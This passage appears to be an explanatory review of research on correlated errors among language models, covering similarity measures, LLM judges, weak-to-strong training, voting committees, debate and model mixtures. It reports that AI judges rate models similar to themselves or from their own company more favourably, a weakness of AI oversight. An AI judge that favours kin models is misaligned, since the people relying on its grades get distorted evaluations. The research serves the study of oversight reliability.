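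Language models from different companies can make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public explanation for this overlap.

They also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable, so this agreement may not all be error.

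### A similarity measure that corrects for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, which uses all the questions:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has n options, chance agreement is

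a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1).

CAPA is 0 for models that agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy, and higher for models that agree more. Suppose two fully confident models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly, and that both are right on 50% of the questions and both are wrong on 30%.

| Questions on which both choose the same wrong option | Observed agreement | CAPA |
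|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.15 |
| 20% | 70% | 0.49 |
| 30% | 80% | 0.66 |

An older measure, error consistency, is 0.58 in all three cases because it ignores which wrong option each model chose.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding. If this trend continues, the most accurate models, which people most want on a committee, will also be the most likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

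### How much agreement to expect without a link

Both studies assume that independent models choose among the wrong options at random, which is a weak baseline because some wrong options attract more errors than others. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, near-match options attracted 34.4% of the errors on Arabic questions, compared with 26.9% for options picked from unrelated groups. If 70% of each model's wrong answers go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the third, two unrelated models that are both wrong will agree 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01).

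Faulty answer keys can have an even larger effect. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as making the same mistake. The table below shows this effect for unrelated models on four-option questions if 5% of the key is wrong and the models choose at random on questions they cannot answer.

| True accuracy of each model | Agreement when both are marked wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
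| 60% | 37% | 0.03 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.28 |

With a perfect key, the agreement would be 33% and CAPA would be 0 in both rows. As models become more accurate, errors in the key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. A small number of faulty entries could therefore produce the pattern that both studies found, in which better models seem to share more errors. The calculation does not measure how much of the observed pattern comes from faulty entries.

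The difficulty of the questions matters too. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from both leaderboards with a model from educational testing. It gives the probability of a correct response as

Φ(aθ + d),

where θ is the language model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how strongly ability affects the result, and Φ converts the total into a probability. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so difficulty included how tempting each wrong option was. With difficulty in the baseline, the excess correlation between models fell sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

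This does not prove that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers. If all the models share a mistake, the question looks hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which showed no excess correlation when analysed alone but did once models from other companies were included. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. In the Hugging Face data, the models clustered by maker and family rather than by strength in particular subjects, so some of the sharing there is probably real. The question is still open for HELM.

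A committee's vote fails when most members are wrong on the same question, whatever the cause of their errors. Knight and Leveson's programs similarly failed on the same hard inputs. The remedy depends on the cause, since adding a model from another company will not help much if the question is hard for every model.

### Nine judges and two votes

A better test would measure difficulty independently of the models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The study treated the majority label as correct and used disagreement among the people as the measure of difficulty. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, judged 1,000 items from each of three data sets.

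On the main data set, the judges had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the effective number of judges was 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The majority was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of this gap, or 13.5% when Kohli graded difficulty more finely. But an item can be easy for people and hard for language models, so these figures may understate the role of difficulty.

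| Data set | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The comparison slightly favours the single judge, because a developer can identify the best judge only by checking answers against the labels. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the weights came from the correct labels.

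Two later studies both found that judges make correlated errors, but they differ on how this affects the panel's results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are worth 3.5 independent ones. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In *SynthAVE* (July 2026), 21 judge configurations checked product data for online shops. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it did better than every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family was worth more than adding a new prompt for an existing one.

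### Judges that favour similar models

A judge can also share errors with the model it is judging. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and on none of the other 20, but it gives the judge's wrong answer on 12 of them, so it scores 72 instead of 60. A stronger model is right on all 80 and on 10 of the other 20, but it gives the judge's wrong answer on 6, so it scores 86 instead of 90. The measured gap between the two models is 14 points instead of 30. On HELM, judges did overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones, and they often overrated models from their own company most.

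Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models, without an answer key. Among models of equal accuracy, those more similar to the judge received higher scores, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

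Excluding a model from judging its own answers is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair. However, these results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that establishing a cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

### Learning from a weaker model

Differences between models can also help in training. In weak-to-strong training, a small model adapted to a task labels examples, and a larger model learns from those labels. The larger model can become more accurate than the smaller one. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks.

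| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large model before training | 75.1% |
| Small model that supplies the labels | 79.2% |
| Large model after learning from those labels | 82.5% |
| Large model after learning from correct labels | 86.3% |

The large model improved more on tasks where it had been less similar to the small one. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for differences in accuracy, so similarity explains only a modest part of the variation.

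One analysis of where the improvement came from used test questions that the small model got right and that the large model got wrong even after training on correct labels. When trained on the small model's labels instead, the large model answered 42% of these questions correctly, so it had learned something from the small model that correct labels had not brought out. A supervisor that makes different mistakes can therefore be useful even if its overall accuracy is lower.

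### Fifteen votes on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested fifteen newer models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, and the others included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and much weaker models such as Command R.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
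| Command R, the weakest model | 57.7% |
| At least one of the 15 correct | 98.4% |

The models' accuracy averaged about 75%. Fifteen independent models of that accuracy would reach a correct majority on about 98% of the questions, so coinciding mistakes made the vote much less accurate. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Command R's vote also counted as much as Gemini's, and a committee of only the best few models might have done better.

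Manrique and colleagues conclude from the last row that the models collectively know nearly all the answers. But if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be correct on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of four-option questions. The 98.4% therefore does not show how much an ideal way of combining the answers could gain.

Some of the hardest questions were unfair. A few depended on a document the models had not received, and at least one concerned a court ruling issued after their training. One answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". The models' errors on such questions coincide but reveal little about the models.

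### Errors in estimates and forecasts

Numerical answers allow a more precise analysis because errors can cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion weights answered 529 questions, each about 350 times. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten and divided each one into three parts:

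error = the model's overall bias + its extra error on this question + the error of this run.

Suppose the true answer is 10,000 and three runs of a model give 800,000, 1,000,000 and 1,250,000. Their geometric mean is 1,000,000. Averaging has cancelled the errors that differ between runs, but the result is still 100 times too high because the runs share an error.

In the experiment, the error that all runs shared made up 91% of the variation in error across questions. Thirty runs were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the typical error by 1.7%. If the runs had been right on average for each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%, because the rest of their error was almost uncorrelated. The answers came in separate batches, and some models' prompts differed between batches. When the researchers subtracted a model's average error on a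 question within a batch, the correlations between its runs were between −0.01 and 0.03. When they subtracted the average over all batches instead, the correlation reached 0.65 for one model, because runs in the same batch shared the effect of its prompt.

Different models shared much of this error as well. All 15 overestimated quantities below about one million and underestimated larger ones. Errors in single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, which limits even a very large committee to about 1.7 effective members. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, but removing those questions changed the shared errors only slightly. The study did not include frontier models, and extended reasoning, which might have reduced some of the errors, was switched off.

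In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that they behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Spiro defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and all three models face the same outcome. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters pick unrelated numbers around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.04, so their errors correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86 even though their forecasts are uncorrelated.

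On average, GPT-4o overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. Because the models share this bias, averaging their forecasts still leaves an overestimate of 11 points.

### Choosing members by accuracy and correlation

Weak members can make a committee less accurate than its best model, even if all the models' errors are independent. For example, if one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time. A developer therefore has to weigh each model's accuracy against what it adds to the others.

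Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proposed a method for this in February, for questions with two possible answers. They describe errors with a Gaussian copula, which builds correlated right-or-wrong results from normally distributed variables. In its simplest form, each model j has a hidden score

Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j,

where U is common to all the models, ξ_j is the model's own random part, and ρ is the correlation between two models' scores. The model is wrong if Z_j falls below a threshold τ, which sets its error rate.

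This gives an exact limit on how accurate a committee can be. With very many models, the individual parts average out, and the majority is wrong whenever each model is more likely to be wrong than right. This happens when √ρ U is below τ, which has probability Φ(τ/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, τ is −0.84, and the limits are as follows.

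| Correlation ρ of the hidden scores | Error rate of an unlimited committee |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 11.7% |
| 0.8 | 17.3% |

To choose a committee, the method starts with the model whose answers give the most information about the right answer. It then repeatedly adds the model whose answers give the most information beyond what the chosen models' answers already provide. This requires labelled examples. If the models' errors were independent, the method would pick the most accurate models.

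The researchers tested 12 models on yes-or-no medical questions. The method's five-member committees had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and about 17% for GPT-5-chat alone. In one run, the method combined GPT-5-chat with GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A rival method that penalised overlapping answers instead selected Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-nano, which were only about 66% accurate, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. Determinantal point processes need a separate quality term because selecting for diversity alone can likewise favour inaccurate models.

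On general-knowledge questions, the method reduced the error rate of a six-member committee from 14.9% to 14.1%. Using all 13 available models raised the error rate to about 17%, because 13 yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns and the labelled examples covered too few of them.

### Mixing models or asking the best one again

Committees can also write a joint answer. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), several models answer a question, and another model combines their answers. With only open models, this method beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a GPT-4 judge compares answers to everyday requests.

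Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the benefit came from using different models. They replaced the six models' answers with six answers from the best of them, WizardLM-2, and kept the same combining model. The score rose from 59.1% to 65.7%. The mixture had included much poorer answers, since the weakest model scored 25.4% alone and WizardLM-2 scored 53.1%. The mixture still beat WizardLM-2 alone, and the 2024 paper had reached 65.1% with a second round of combining.

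Li and colleagues also used three models with different specialities: general knowledge, code and mathematics. They tried 13 mixtures of six answers and compared them with six answers from the specialist for each task. The same general-knowledge model combined the answers in both cases.

| | General knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best mixture for that task | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
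| Six answers from the specialist | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| One answer from the specialist | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |

Mixing models never did better than repeatedly asking the right specialist, but a developer must know which specialist that is. When Li and colleagues combined the three tasks into one, two mixtures beat repeated answers from a single model by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points. Across more than 200 experiments, quality and variety both helped, but quality mattered more.

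Fortuna and Bertalanič found much the same when they tested 4,928 mixtures of two to five models on Fermi problems. The typical mixture had about 6% less error than the average of teams made of copies of each member, but none was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Among five-model mixtures, the team's error depended almost entirely on its members' average accuracy (a correlation of 0.98) and had hardly any relation to how correlated their errors were.

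Asking one model repeatedly provides no redundancy. A committee is more likely to beat its best member when the members are about equally good and much of their error is not shared. In the Fermi study's smallest test, counting objects in containers, averaging 30 runs of one model reduced its error by 21.7%. That test also had the smallest share of error common to all runs.

### Debate

In a debate, models see one another's answers and then revise their own. This could help if one model notices a mistake that the others missed, but models can also just copy the majority.

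Fortuna and Bertalanič tested three-round debates between copies of the same model. In teams of five, debate reduced the spread of answers by 93%, and for most models, at least three of the five copies ended with the same number on at least half the questions. The error the copies shared barely changed. The average error was 2.28 powers of ten for a single answer, 2.25 for the average of five answers and 2.23 after the debate, which took 15 times as much generation as a single answer.

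When each copy revised its answer without seeing the others, the error fell by at least as much as it did with debate, and the spread of answers grew. The small improvement therefore did not come from the exchange of views, and debate mostly removed disagreement that might have served as a warning. A software fault showed some copies the wrong numbers from their teammates, but excluding those teams did not change this result. Excluding them did make the results for teams of different models too uncertain to use, so the experiment does not show whether debate helps when the members know different things.

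### Training models for different roles

A developer who can retrain the models can also train them to differ. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) starts with several copies of one language model and trains each on its own data set. Some copies become generators, which answer a question, and others become critics, which assess all the answers and then select or write the best one. The training is meant to lead the generators to reason in different ways.

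The generators are redundant because they have the same task. A critic has a different task, so it cannot simply replace a failed generator, but it may catch a generator's mistake. But all the copies begin with the same knowledge, so a critic may miss a mistake that it shares with the generators.

The differences here come from the training data, as in bagging, and no loss term pushes the models' errors apart. Turkmen and colleagues' method uses error correlation only to choose among models that are already trained. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, described earlier, did apply negative correlation learning across the members of a language model ensemble, but without a significant gain on unfamiliar text. DQO and GCPO, the determinant-based training methods described earlier, compare several answers from a single model.

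One could also use a determinant to select a committee from separate language models, as one could to select networks for an ensemble. Selection needs only the models' answers to labelled questions. Training with a determinant-based objective requires access to the weights of at least one model, which a customer who uses rival companies' models only over the internet does not have.
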